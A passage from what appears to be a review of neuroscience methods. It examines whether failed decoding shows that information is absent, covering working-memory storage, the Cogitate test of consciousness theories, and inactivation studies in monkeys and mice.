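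The study contradicts the claim that unattended items are stored without neural activity. As its authors acknowledge, it does not rule out a contribution from synapses, because the firing could be a by-product of synaptic changes or could refresh them.

Some theorists of latent memory have accommodated the result by separating what a memory does from how neurons hold it. *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory* (2020) defines an item as latent if it is not currently guiding behaviour, and suggests that one way to keep it apart from active items is to store it in a different brain area. This definition preserves a real distinction, but it no longer implies that latent items are silent, since a latent item may have plenty of activity in the frontal eye fields.

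### Activity before the flash

Christophel and colleagues had not tested the flash. Barbosa and colleagues therefore reanalysed the EEG recordings from the 2017 study, looking for the unattended grating in the delay before the flash. They used alpha power, the strength of oscillations at 8 to 12 cycles per second, because an earlier study had decoded remembered locations from it more reliably than from stimulus-evoked voltage. During the delay, alpha power tracked the orientation of the unattended grating but not that of the grating people could forget.

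The evidence from voltage was more mixed. When the researchers smoothed the signal, averaged decoding over the last 200 milliseconds before the flash and pooled trials from all participants, the result for the unattended grating was p = 0.06. This does not establish that the grating was decodable, or that its memory was silent. They then used half of the trials to select the sessions with the best decoding early in the delay, and tested the other half. In these sessions, voltage carried information about the unattended grating throughout the delay (p = 0.002) and just before the flash (p = 0.039), but the forgettable grating still could not be decoded.

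This null result reflected a lack of sensitivity, since the same electrodes and trials contained the information. It is less certain what that information was. Alpha power often follows spatial attention, and people might have remembered a tilt as a position, such as the point where a stripe would meet the edge of the disc. Barbosa and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. It would change what the signal represented, but activity would still have distinguished the unattended orientations.

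If the memory was active before the flash, the rise in decoding afterwards needs another explanation. Barbosa and colleagues found that the flash made voltage less variable from trial to trial. When they reduced the noise in a simulation by 30% and left the signal unchanged, decoding improved. That reduction multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 1.43, which would raise the accuracy of an ideal two-way classifier from 60% to 64%. The rise in the real data also depended on the baseline, the period whose voltage researchers subtract from the rest of the trial. With a baseline early in the trial, no increase was visible.

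The reanalysis by Barbosa and colleagues also had a flawed baseline. They originally reported that the flash improved decoding only in sessions where the unattended grating was already decodable. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2022) withdrew this claim in *Correction* because their baseline contained traces of the memory, which invalidated the comparison with chance. The findings from before the flash did not depend on that comparison.

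Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025), from the group behind the flash method, have since tried to show that the flash does more than reduce noise. In *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, they report that decoding and behaviour both improved when the flash matched the remembered item on a feature that did not matter for the task. A general fall in noise would not obviously depend on a match, so the result suggests that the flash acts on networks specific to the remembered item. Those networks could still have been weakly active before the flash.

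### A longer delay

In the most recent reply, *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*, Weng, Borst and Akyürek (2026) asked whether alpha power reflects every remembered item or only the one that people need next. Their 28 participants each completed 1,728 trials. In each trial, they had to remember two gratings, knowing which would be tested first, and that test came after a delay of either one or three seconds.

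With a one-second delay, alpha power carried information about both gratings until late in the delay, much as Barbosa and colleagues had found. With a three-second delay, the last 600 milliseconds contained clear information about the grating tested first, with a Bayes factor of 21 in favour of decoding. For the other grating, the Bayes factor was 0.59 from alpha power and 0.51 from voltage, yet people answered correctly about it on 79% of trials. Weng and colleagues conclude that alpha power serves attention and that the other item enters an "activity-quiescent" state. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (2024) uses the same term, which is more cautious than "silent" because it allows for undetected activity.

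The results support the first conclusion better than the second. In alpha power, decoding was significantly weaker for the second grating than for the first, so priority clearly matters. But for the second grating, Bayes factors of 0.59 and 0.51 favour chance by less than two to one. Starting from even odds, they would still leave a 37% or 34% probability that the grating was decodable. Weng and colleagues also concede that the item may have moved to activity that EEG cannot detect, and cite the 2018 fMRI study as a reason to think so.

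The results from the flashes were inconclusive. After three seconds, the first flash did not reliably reveal the second grating (p = 0.06). Weng and colleagues do not consider this result very informative, because the effect is small even after short delays. A later flash clearly revealed this grating, but by then people were preparing to be tested on it, and alpha power already carried information about it 100 milliseconds before the flash.

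The timing is also a problem for the synaptic theory. Decoding of the second grating fell to or near baseline within about a second and a half. Weng and colleagues note that, according to models, short-term synaptic traces run out at roughly the same time. If the models are right, such traces could not easily have carried the memory through the rest of the delay without being refreshed.

### Recordings from single neurons

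Electrodes inside the brain can show more directly whether neurons keep firing. In *Unattended working memory items are coded by persistent activity*, Paluch, Magnuski and colleagues (2025) recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in 12 patients. Doctors had implanted the electrodes to find the source of the patients' epileptic seizures (Science in Poland). The patients held two familiar pictures in memory and shifted their attention between them. Neurons that respond selectively to one of the pictures kept firing when that picture was unattended, although the pattern of activity changed after the attention cue.

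Paluch and colleagues could decode the unattended picture on single trials from these preselected neurons, but not from all the neurons they had recorded in the region. Adding neurons cannot remove information, so the failure with the full set is a false negative, probably caused by the many irrelevant neurons. A researcher who had run only that analysis could have reported another case of a memory held without activity.

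Other recordings from the same lobe fit silent storage better. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (2021) describes neurons that fell silent and then became active again. The study interprets this as a sign of a hidden memory state, but notes that other parts of the brain could have maintained the item during the silence.

Similar gaps appear in monkeys. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, recorded from large groups of neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex at the same time, so they could follow a memory within a single trial. The neurons alternated between "On" states, in which they carried information about the memory, and "Off" states, in which they lost their selectivity and their firing returned to spontaneous levels. Averaging over many trials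 can hide such gaps if they occur at different times in different trials.

Something must carry the memory across an Off state, but it need not be synapses, because each recording covers only a small local population and neurons elsewhere may keep firing. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (2025) also cites evidence that persistent firing matters for behaviour, since errors are more likely on trials where it is reduced.

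A drop in firing can be part of how the brain holds a memory. In the preprint *Brain-wide single-neuron bases of working memory for sounds in humans*, Berger, Billig and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,269 neurons while people remembered a tone. Most of the neurons whose activity changed during the delay fired less than at baseline, so anyone looking only for raised firing would have missed them.

### The remaining case for silent storage

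Experiments with fMRI, EEG and single neurons support one part of the original inference, that attention changes how the brain holds an item. But there is now direct evidence from the parietal and frontal cortex and the medial temporal lobe against the further claim that the brain holds unattended items without any activity.

The magnetic pulse experiments offer better evidence of silent storage than the flash experiments. Barbosa and colleagues found that the pulse made EEG voltage more variable across trials, whereas the flash made it less variable. Variability also increased in their simulation of silent storage, because a faint synaptic trace either comes back fully or not at all. They regard the pulse experiments as possible evidence of silent traces, but caution that small shifts in the coil's position could also increase variability.

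They would rather look for silent traces of memories that people no longer need, because decoders are expected to find nothing there and any lasting effect must come from something other than sustained activity. After a trial ends, neurons that helped hold its memory fire more synchronously for a while, and a magnetic pulse between trials can increase the old memory's influence on the next response. Recent activity therefore seems to leave a trace that decoders do not pick up. But these traces are involuntary, so they do not show that people can use them to hold something on purpose.

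Even if an unattended item had no activity anywhere for several seconds, it would not have to be stored by short-term synaptic change. *Refresh my memory* presents evidence that episodic memory, the long-term record of particular events, influences working memory even over short delays. People might retrieve the uncued item from episodic memory when the second cue appears. Episodic memory would need no sustained firing during the delay, and unlike the calcium trace, it would not fade after a few seconds.

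## Can failed decoding in prefrontal cortex count against a theory of consciousness?

Theories of consciousness disagree about where the brain represents what a person is aware of, and decoding seems to offer a way to choose between them. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain amplifies information about it and broadcasts that information across a network of sensory, parietal and especially prefrontal areas. Supporters call the sudden amplification "ignition". If prefrontal neurons help broadcast information about a face, their activity should depend on what the face looks like.

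Higher-order theories hold that a perception becomes conscious when the brain forms a further representation of it, which many supporters also place in the prefrontal cortex. In some versions, this representation supplies the content of the experience, so researchers should find that content in the prefrontal cortex. In others, the prefrontal cortex only makes content in visual areas conscious and need not hold a copy of every detail.

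Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters expect phi to be highest towards the back of the cortex, where dense local connections form something like a grid. They think a person could see a face without any contribution from the prefrontal cortex.

### The argument from null findings

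Opponents of prefrontal theories point to studies in which prefrontal activity did not follow what people saw. Frässle and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular rivalry*, showed a different image to each eye. People then see one image at a time and switch between them every few seconds, although the images stay the same. The researchers could tell from eye movements and pupil size which image a person was seeing. When people did not have to report the switches, the frontal activity that usually accompanies them was largely missing. They concluded that frontal activity relates to introspection and action, not to perception.

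Odegaard, Knight and Lau (2017) replied to this kind of argument in *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?*, arguing that the case against the prefrontal cortex depends on methods with limited sensitivity. They cited recordings from neurons as evidence in its favor. In one such study, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2012) showed a different image to each of a monkey's eyes in a way that hid one image from awareness. Neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex fired according to which image the animal should have been able to see.

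This reply resembles the explanation for the failure to decode face identity in macaques, where researchers using electrodes found a code that had not been detected with fMRI. It is plausible for the prefrontal cortex because Bhandari and colleagues found a lower base rate of successful fMRI decoding there. But finding one kind of content in a recording does not show that every other kind is present.

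In *Minority reports*, Michel and Morales (2019) examined the claim that prefrontal activity reflects only the act of reporting, and conceded that reporting may explain some results. In a 2001 experiment by Dehaene and colleagues, for example, people named a briefly flashed word if they saw it and did nothing if they did not, so reporting and seeing always went together. In most later experiments, people had to respond on every trial, including those on which they saw nothing, so responding cannot by itself explain why prefrontal activity was higher when they saw something.

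Critics can reply that reporting a seen stimulus takes more mental work than reporting an unseen one, such as holding the stimulus in memory. Michel and Morales see little reason to think the two kinds of report rely on different abilities. They also argue that prefrontal activity differs between seen and unseen stimuli even when people make no report, which conflicts with the simplest reading of the 2014 result. That result also concerned the overall level of activity, which can stay the same while the pattern across neurons changes.

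In *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex without subjective reports*, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) used electrode arrays to record from many prefrontal neurons at once while macaques experienced binocular rivalry between patterns moving in different directions. The animals did not have to report what they saw, because their eyes reflexively followed whichever pattern they were seeing. The researchers could decode the perceived pattern from the activity across these neurons.

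This is good evidence that some perceptual content reaches the prefrontal cortex even when the animal makes no report. It does not show that the animal needs this prefrontal activity to be conscious of the content, because the prefrontal cortex may receive a copy of what the visual areas have already made conscious. The activity may also reflect the monkey thinking about what it sees, which it can do without being asked. The result removes one objection to prefrontal theories but does not confirm them.

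### An agreed test

The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of workspace theory, supporters of integrated information theory, and researchers committed to neither. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Its authors include Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist, and Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, leading integrated information theorists. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

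The study had 256 participants. Of these, 120 had fMRI scans, 102 had MEG recordings and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and false fonts, which are letter-like shapes from no real alphabet. Each category had 20 items, which could face forwards, left or right. Items stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

At the start of each block, participants learned two targets to watch for. The targets were a particular face and object in some blocks and a particular letter and false font in others, so each category was relevant to the task in only some blocks. Orientation was never relevant. The researchers used a third of the fMRI and MEG data to refine their analyses, preregistered the refined versions and ran them on the rest. The final decoding analyses included 73 people with fMRI, 65 with MEG and 29 patients, whose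 electrodes covered 576 prefrontal and 583 posterior sites.

Workspace theory would pass only if the researchers could decode both category and orientation from the prefrontal cortex, and decoding just one would count as a failure. They needed to separate only one pair of categories and decode orientation for only one kind of stimulus, but category decoding also had to carry over between tasks. For example, a classifier trained on faces and objects in blocks where they were relevant had to work in blocks where they were irrelevant.

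Integrated information theorists predicted that decoding would work best in posterior areas and that adding prefrontal signals would not improve it. But the consortium did not treat this prediction as critical for integrated information theory, which concerns the information a network has from its own perspective rather than what an outside observer can extract. A decoding failure could therefore count much more against workspace theory than against integrated information theory.

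### Category and orientation

The table gives approximate accuracies for telling faces from objects (chance is 50%) and for identifying which way a face was turned (chance is 33%).

| Method | Category, posterior | Category, prefrontal | Face orientation, posterior | Face orientation, prefrontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intracranial electrodes | over 95% | 70% | 95% | not above chance |
| MEG | above chance | above chance | 75% | 35% |
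| fMRI | 75% | 60% | 45% | not above chance |

All three methods decoded category from the prefrontal cortex, even when the classifier was trained on one task and tested on another. With intracranial electrodes, a classifier trained at one moment worked for only about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds in the prefrontal cortex, but for roughly as long as the picture was visible in posterior areas. With fMRI, prefrontal decoding succeeded only in parts of the middle and inferior frontal cortex.

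Orientation was much harder to decode from the prefrontal cortex. The consortium could not decode it from fMRI or intracranial recordings for any of the four categories, and could decode it from MEG only for faces. Accuracy for faces was only about two percentage points above chance, but the Bayes factor in favour of decoding was nearly 12,000, according to the study's supplement, so chance variation is an unlikely explanation. However, researchers have to estimate where in the brain an MEG signal came from, and some of the strong orientation signal from the back of the brain may have leaked into the estimate for the prefrontal cortex. The consortium could not rule this out.

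If the MEG signal did come from the prefrontal cortex, it would meet the agreed rule, because decoding orientation for one kind of stimulus was enough. The consortium had planned to weight the methods differently, but it admits that the field lacks a formal way to combine their results. It still counted the orientation result as a challenge for workspace theory. In practice, the judgement depended on how seriously to take the leakage.

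### How strong is the orientation null?

Poor recordings or inattentive participants cannot easily explain the failure to decode orientation from the prefrontal cortex, because the experiment had good positive controls. Decoders recovered category from the same prefrontal electrodes and voxels in the same participants, and they recovered orientation from posterior areas on the same trials.

In the electrode data, category decoding fell from about 45 points above chance in posterior areas to 20 in prefrontal areas. If orientation decoding had moved toward chance by the same proportion, it would have been about 60% in prefrontal areas, which the analysis should easily have detected. The same rough calculation for fMRI gives only about 38%, which would have been easier to miss. The electrode result is therefore good evidence against a prefrontal orientation code that is as easy for this method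 to detect as the category code.

For a weaker code, the Bayes factors give less assurance. With the electrodes, they favoured chance over decoding by 5.11 to 8.65. To calculate them, the consortium compared chance with an alternative in which every accuracy from 0% to 100% was equally likely. If a classifier gets k of n independent trials right and chance is p₀, the Bayes factor in favour of chance is

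BF₀₁ = (n + 1) × [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p₀^k × (1 − p₀)^(n − k).

The intracranial version of the experiment had 160 face trials per person. If a decoder classified a third of them correctly, the Bayes factor would favour chance by about 11 to 1. With 60 correct, or 37.5%, it would still favour chance by 5.7 to 1. But if the alternative included only accuracies between 33% and 45%, a more realistic range for a faint signal, the same 60 correct trials would slightly favour decoding, by about 1.3 to 1. The real analysis was more complicated, since it balanced the three orientations and averaged over repeated tests. The example still shows that Bayes factors of this size, against such a broad alternative, do not rule out a small effect.

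The fMRI results varied across the prefrontal cortex. Depending on the analysis, 34% to 55% of voxels had Bayes factors above 3 in favour of chance and 1% to 9% had evidence for decoding, so at least a third were inconclusive. The MEG results for objects, letters and false fonts were also inconclusive, with Bayes factors of only 2 to 2.8 in favour of chance.

Some of the study's other null results must be false negatives. MEG could decode the orientation of objects from posterior areas but fMRI and the electrodes could not, and visual cortex certainly responds differently to an object seen from different sides. A separate analysis of the electrode data found no information about individual items in the prefrontal cortex, but it also found none about face identity in posterior areas, even though participants could pick out a particular face as a target. That analysis used only three presentations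 of each item per patient. Its null result in the prefrontal cortex is therefore very weak evidence that identity is not represented there.

Significant decoding covered less of the brain in the smaller fMRI sample of 35 people than in the sample of 73. The supplement attributes this to the number of participants. The consortium also had fewer patients with electrodes than the 50 it had hoped for, because the pandemic forced it to stop at 34.

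### Three interpretations

The theorists and the neutral researchers wrote separate interpretations of the data. The consortium accepts that category information reaches the prefrontal cortex whatever the task, but treats the results for orientation and identity as a key challenge to workspace theory. Participants saw which way the faces were turned, so if the prefrontal cortex broadcasts all conscious content, it should have carried information about orientation. The consortium suggests that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only some content, such as abstract categories. The same results challenge higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of experience, but not those in which it only makes content represented elsewhere conscious.

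Melanie Boly, Koch and Tononi think the findings support integrated information theory. They stress that decoding succeeded consistently in posterior areas and often failed in the prefrontal cortex. As they had predicted, adding prefrontal signals to posterior ones also did not improve accuracy in MEG or with the electrodes. For the electrodes, the Bayes factor against an improvement in telling faces from objects was about 19,000. But posterior accuracy was already above 95%, which left little room for improvement. Workspace theorists also expected no improvement, because on their theory the prefrontal cortex passes information on without adding to it. This result therefore does not favour either theory.

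Dehaene gives more weight to the successful decoding of category than to the failed decoding of orientation. Other researchers had concluded from earlier null results that the prefrontal cortex did not carry conscious content, and he thinks the category results refute this. He seems to be right, at least about the presence of category information. He thinks the orientation code is probably there too, but too finely intermingled to detect with fMRI, MEG or large electrodes, which pool signals from tens of thousands of cells. In his part of the supplement, he cites the recordings by Kapoor and colleagues in support.

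Dehaene also questions whether participants were aware of orientation, since they never needed it. The consortium had checked awareness by giving 39 other people a surprise memory test. They remembered objects and letters equally well whether or not these had been relevant to the task, but remembered faces and false fonts less well when these had been irrelevant. The test makes it likely that participants saw the pictures. However, people were asked only whether they had seen an item before, not which way it had faced, so the test cannot settle whether participants were aware of orientation.

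Integrated information theorists also had to explain a null result. They had predicted that posterior areas would maintain conscious content for as long as a picture was visible, but information about face orientation faded there after half a second. Boly, Koch and Tononi suggest that small eye movements may have shifted the image onto different neurons, and they note that only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas. Like Dehaene's explanation, theirs could be true but came after the result.

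### What preregistration can settle

After a failed decoding, a theory's defenders can still suggest that the information was there in a format the decoder couldn't read, but preregistration makes several other objections harder to raise. Both groups of theorists approved a list of brain regions before the final analyses, so they can't easily say that the researchers looked in the wrong place. They also agreed beforehand that the combination of methods was the most conclusive available, so everyone can see if they change their minds after the results.

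Preregistration does not change q, the probability that the code's format is unreadable, because q depends on the neurons. But by signing the rule, the theorists implied that they thought q was fairly low. Suppose the methods would detect a readable code 95% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate. If q were 0.8, workspace theory would fail the orientation test 77% of the time even if it were true, and few theorists would accept such a test.

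If q were 0.1, a null result would lower the probability of workspace theory from 50% to 13%, relative to a rival theory in which the prefrontal cortex carries no orientation information. If q were 0.8, the probability would fall only to 45%. Someone who thinks prefrontal codes are usually too intermingled for these methods can reasonably treat the null result as weak evidence, but should then explain why the test seemed fair in advance.

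Dehaene has a partial answer. He did not invent the mixed code to save the theory, since Kapoor and colleagues published their recordings in 2022, before the final version of the preregistration that December. He also specifies that recording from many single neurons should succeed. His explanation therefore meets part of the standard for a good appeal to hidden formats, but it was not included in the agreed rule. He must also explain why category was decodable and orientation was not. Perhaps prefrontal neurons that prefer the same category cluster together, while those that prefer the same orientation do not. Viewpoint and identity differ in this way in one of the macaque face patches, but no one has shown the same for category and orientation in the human prefrontal cortex.

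Workspace theorists had predicted a second ignition when each picture disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in that analysis showed the predicted pattern. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that insensitivity cannot explain this result, because other areas responded clearly when the pictures disappeared and prefrontal sites responded strongly when they appeared. Those responses rule out dead electrodes or a generally poor signal, but prefrontal cortex may still have responded to the disappearance in a different format, or participants may have stopped paying attention by then, a possibility Dehaene raises.

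The agreement also left some doubt about what would count as prefrontal evidence. Integrated information theorists had allowed that the inferior frontal sulcus, which workspace theorists counted as prefrontal, might contribute to consciousness because of its cell structure. In the fMRI analysis by region, the sulcus was one of only two prefrontal regions where decoding of faces and objects carried over between tasks. Both groups could therefore accept a positive result there.

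A more basic difficulty is that predictions about brain areas do not follow from a theory alone. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* describes the Cogitate predictions as new but peripheral, since they depend on many assumptions about neurons that the theories do not contain. The consortium likewise acknowledges that theorists could change the proposed biology and keep the core of the theory. For example, workspace theorists could propose that the broadcasting network sends out a summary of each face while visual areas hold the details. They would then have to give up the claim that the prefrontal cortex represents all conscious content, which was one reason to test the theory there.

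Michel and Morales write that researchers speak of "the prefrontal cortex" as a whole because no one yet knows which mechanisms within it might support consciousness. A theory that leaves open the region, the neurons and the format of the representation can be revised to fit almost any null result. Once its supporters commit to a format, a failure to decode can count more strongly against it.

### Seen and unseen stimuli

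The Cogitate experiment had another limit that better decoding would not have removed. The researchers assumed that participants were aware of every picture, and did not compare responses to seen and unseen pictures. Visual neurons can respond selectively to images even in anaesthetised animals, so Dehaene argues that the posterior results could reflect unconscious processing. The consortium replies that it wanted to test whether the proposed mechanisms were present during clear conscious experience, not to find everything that distinguishes conscious from unconscious perception. The design is sensible for testing whether prefrontal content is necessary, because if that content were absent, defenders of a theory that requires it could not argue that the picture was too faint to see.

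Studies that do compare seen and unseen stimuli have not settled the matter. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings made inside the human skull, finds the results broadly consistent with correlates of consciousness in sensory areas beyond the primary ones. This fits posterior theories well, but activity in those areas could also be necessary without being sufficient, as workspace theorists believe. The consortium has announced a second experiment with seen and unseen stimuli. To answer Dehaene's objection about orientation, it would need to establish whether people noticed which way a face was turned, not only whether they saw a face.

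*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of both theories in monkeys and mice, with rules for prefrontal decoding fixed in advance. Recordings from single neurons could show whether prefrontal cortex carries orientation in neurons too intermingled for pooled signals to reveal it. If many neurons together carry orientation when pooled signals do not, Dehaene's explanation will gain support. If a large sample carries category but not orientation, his explanation will become much less plausible. However, it will be harder to establish what the animals were aware of than it was with people.

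## Can silencing a brain region show what decoding cannot?

Even if researchers had decoded face orientation clearly from the prefrontal cortex, the information there could have been a copy that no other area uses. To find out whether an animal uses some information, researchers usually change its brain activity and watch its behaviour. If the animal relies on information in one region, and no other region can supply it, silencing that region should make the animal worse at the task.

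Muscimol, a drug that activates inhibitory receptors, stops nearby neurons from firing for the length of an experimental session. With optogenetics, researchers genetically modify neurons to respond to light and can then silence a patch of cortex with a laser for a fraction of a second.

Silencing a region with muscimol stops scattered neurons as well as clustered ones, so unlike decoding, it works regardless of the format of the code. But it also stops everything else the region does. If behaviour changes, the region probably matters to the task, though perhaps not because of the information the researchers looked for.

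### Decision signals in two areas of the monkey brain

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared two areas long associated with judgements of motion: the middle temporal area (MT), which is the monkey counterpart of the motion area V5/MT+, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal lobe. Neurons in LIP gradually raise or lower their firing as a monkey watches a moving pattern, and the change is steeper when the motion is stronger. Many researchers had therefore thought that LIP might add up the evidence for a decision.

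Two macaques watched a patch of striped elements for about a second and reported which way the overall motion went by looking at one of two targets. For each neuron, the researchers calculated the choice probability, which measures how well its firing predicts the animal's choice when the stimulus is identical, with 0.5 as chance. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. From the recordings alone, LIP would have seemed closer to the decision.

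The researchers then infused muscimol at the sites where they had found the most typical neurons, and used electrodes to confirm that firing had stopped. They measured sensitivity as the slope of the curve relating the monkey's choices to motion strength. Silencing MT in six sessions reduced sensitivity by 68.5%. Performance recovered when they moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, so drowsiness or loss of interest could not explain the reduction.

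Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced sensitivity by 3.7%, which was not significant (p = 0.16), and did not bias the monkeys towards either target. But when the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward, silencing made them choose the one on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often. This positive control showed that the silencing was strong enough to alter some choices.

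Judging from the reported t-value, the 95% confidence interval for the non-significant result runs from a loss of roughly 9% to a gain of 2%. The experiment therefore rules out a contribution nearly as large as MT's, but not a small one. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that LIP may contribute alongside other areas that make it unnecessary in this task.

### Deficits that fade

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had silenced too little of LIP and averaged over too many trials. They mapped the neurons that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, then silenced about one and a half times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues had. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, the researchers used a virus to add an inhibitory receptor to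 LIP neurons, then activated the receptor with the drug clozapine. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

In the first 100 trials after LIP was silenced, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. This bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by trial 500. It was also weaker in later sessions for the three monkeys that received muscimol, although the drug silenced the neurons every time. At the end of their sessions, an experimenter offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side of the mouth, and they still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side. The silencing had therefore not worn off, and the monkeys had recovered only on the task they had practised.

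These findings weaken the case against LIP but do not fully explain the earlier null result. Katz and colleagues had looked for changes within and across sessions and found no early deficit that later disappeared. In 13 sessions, they tracked performance during the drug infusion. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that silencing a smaller area might produce a weaker effect and allow neighbouring neurons to take over more quickly. They also suggest that the striped elements were so conspicuous that the monkeys had little need to add up evidence over time. When Katz and colleagues repeated their test with moving dots, they also found no impairment, but they ran only two such sessions.

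The bias is also hard to interpret. A monkey that paid less attention to one side of space would choose the target there less often, whether or not LIP accumulates evidence. Effects on sensitivity, which would point more directly to a problem with using the evidence, varied between animals. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that silencing LIP on only one side of the brain should produce a bias, because the intact LIP on the other side represents evidence for both choices. Both explanations predict a bias, so the experiment is good evidence that LIP influences these choices but not that it accumulates the evidence for them.

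### Redundancy, compensation and remote effects

An animal may perform normally without a region it ordinarily uses. Another area may already have been carrying the same information (redundancy), or the brain may change how it does the task once the region is silent (compensation).

A simple calculation shows how well redundancy can hide a contribution. Suppose that m areas carry equally good evidence with independent noise, and the brain adds their signals together. Sensitivity is then proportional to √m. Silencing one area reduces it by a fraction

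1 − √((m − 1)/m),

which is 29% with two areas, 11% with five and 5% with ten. If the areas share some of their noise, the loss is smaller still. The interval for LIP, with its limit of about 9%, would thus be compatible with LIP being one of six or more equal contributors.

Jeurissen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which monkeys compensated for the optogenetic suppression of MT neurons within a single trial. The review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes an fMRI study by Wilke and colleagues in which silencing LIP on one side biased monkeys against targets on the opposite side. When the monkeys chose those targets anyway, several frontal, parietal and temporal areas in both hemispheres became more active, which may have been compensatory.

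Side effects create the opposite problem, because silencing one region can disrupt others. Van Dromme, Premereur and colleagues (2016), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Drives Inferotemporal Activations During Three-Dimensional Object Vision*, silenced a parietal area in macaques, which impaired the animals' ability to judge three-dimensional shape. But activity also fell in the inferotemporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects, so the deficit might have arisen there. In contrast, *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, raised firing in LIP by about 28% just before a decision.

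Researchers who find no effect from silencing therefore have to argue that their test was sensitive enough to detect one, just as they do when decoding fails. They have to show that they silenced enough of the region, that they tested the animal before it could adapt, and that no other area could have done the same job. The last condition is the hardest to meet because it requires silencing several regions at once.

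### Decoding and silencing across the mouse cortex

In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) compared decoding with silencing over the whole upper surface of the mouse cortex. Mice saw gratings on a left and a right screen and turned a wheel to bring the one with higher contrast to the centre. If no grating appeared, they had to hold the wheel still. The researchers imaged cortical activity and tested at each point whether they could decode a stimulus, a decision to move, or the direction of the turn. They held the other variables constant in each test, so a decoder for the stimulus could not succeed by detecting the choice.

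The researchers could decode the stimulus only from visual cortex and the secondary motor cortex, a frontal area. Just before a movement, they could tell from most of the imaged cortex whether the mouse was about to move, with the clearest signals in primary motor and somatosensory cortex. They could not decode the direction of the turn in advance from any imaged region.

In other mice, a laser silenced one of 52 sites at a time. Each site was silenced on only about 1.4% of trials, in random order, so the mice had little opportunity to learn to do without it. When both gratings had the same contrast, silencing visual cortex shifted choices away from the opposite side by 35%, and silencing the frontal area shifted them by 22%. Across sites, the bias was larger where the stimulus was easier to decode. Silencing primary motor or somatosensory cortex did not change how often the mice moved, even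 at nearly three times the laser power, although silencing motor cortex slowed their turns.

Briefly silencing visual cortex impaired performance when done up to about 130 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. For the frontal area, the limit was 174 milliseconds. Both limits were close to the time when the silenced area carried the most information about the stimulus.

The researchers also built a model in which activity in the two areas, on both sides of the brain, determined the mouse's choice. Fitted to the imaging data alone, the model predicted that silencing visual cortex would lead to more turns in the wrong direction and that silencing the frontal area would not. A further experiment broadly confirmed this. How much a region mattered, when it mattered and what kind of mistakes followed when it was silenced all matched what we would expect from the decoded information. Together,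 these results are much better evidence that the brain uses that information than decoding accuracy or a behavioural deficit alone.

Zatka-Haas and colleagues are more cautious about the regions that did not seem to matter. They silenced one side of the brain at a time, so the other side may have compensated, and a signal spread over many regions might survive the loss of any one of them. The result may also be specific to their task. In *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex*, mice had to compare numbers of objects they saw over several seconds, and silencing different areas affected their use of evidence over different stretches of time. *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex in perception* found similar coding of visual features in the primary visual cortex of mice trained on different tasks. The mice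 needed visual cortex for longer in some tasks than in others, which a decoder trained on those features would not have revealed.

### Decodable almost everywhere

Recordings from the rest of the brain suggest that decodable signals are common outside the areas an animal needs for a task. The International Brain Laboratory recorded from 139 mice performing a similar task in 12 laboratories. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 621,733 neurons or small clusters of neurons in 279 areas. The main analyses used 201 areas with enough cells whose signals could be clearly separated.

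The researchers could decode how fast the mouse was turning the wheel from 163 of those regions, or 81%. Nearly all of the regions let them decode whether the mouse had just received a reward or an error signal. They could decode the upcoming choice from fewer regions, and the side of the stimulus from fewer still.

The decoding analysis did not separate correlated variables. The mice chose correctly on about 81% of trials, so a decoder trained on the stimulus could partly rely on choice-related activity. A single-neuron analysis that controlled for this correlation found that about 4% of neurons responded according to the upcoming choice and 0.5% according to the side of the stimulus.

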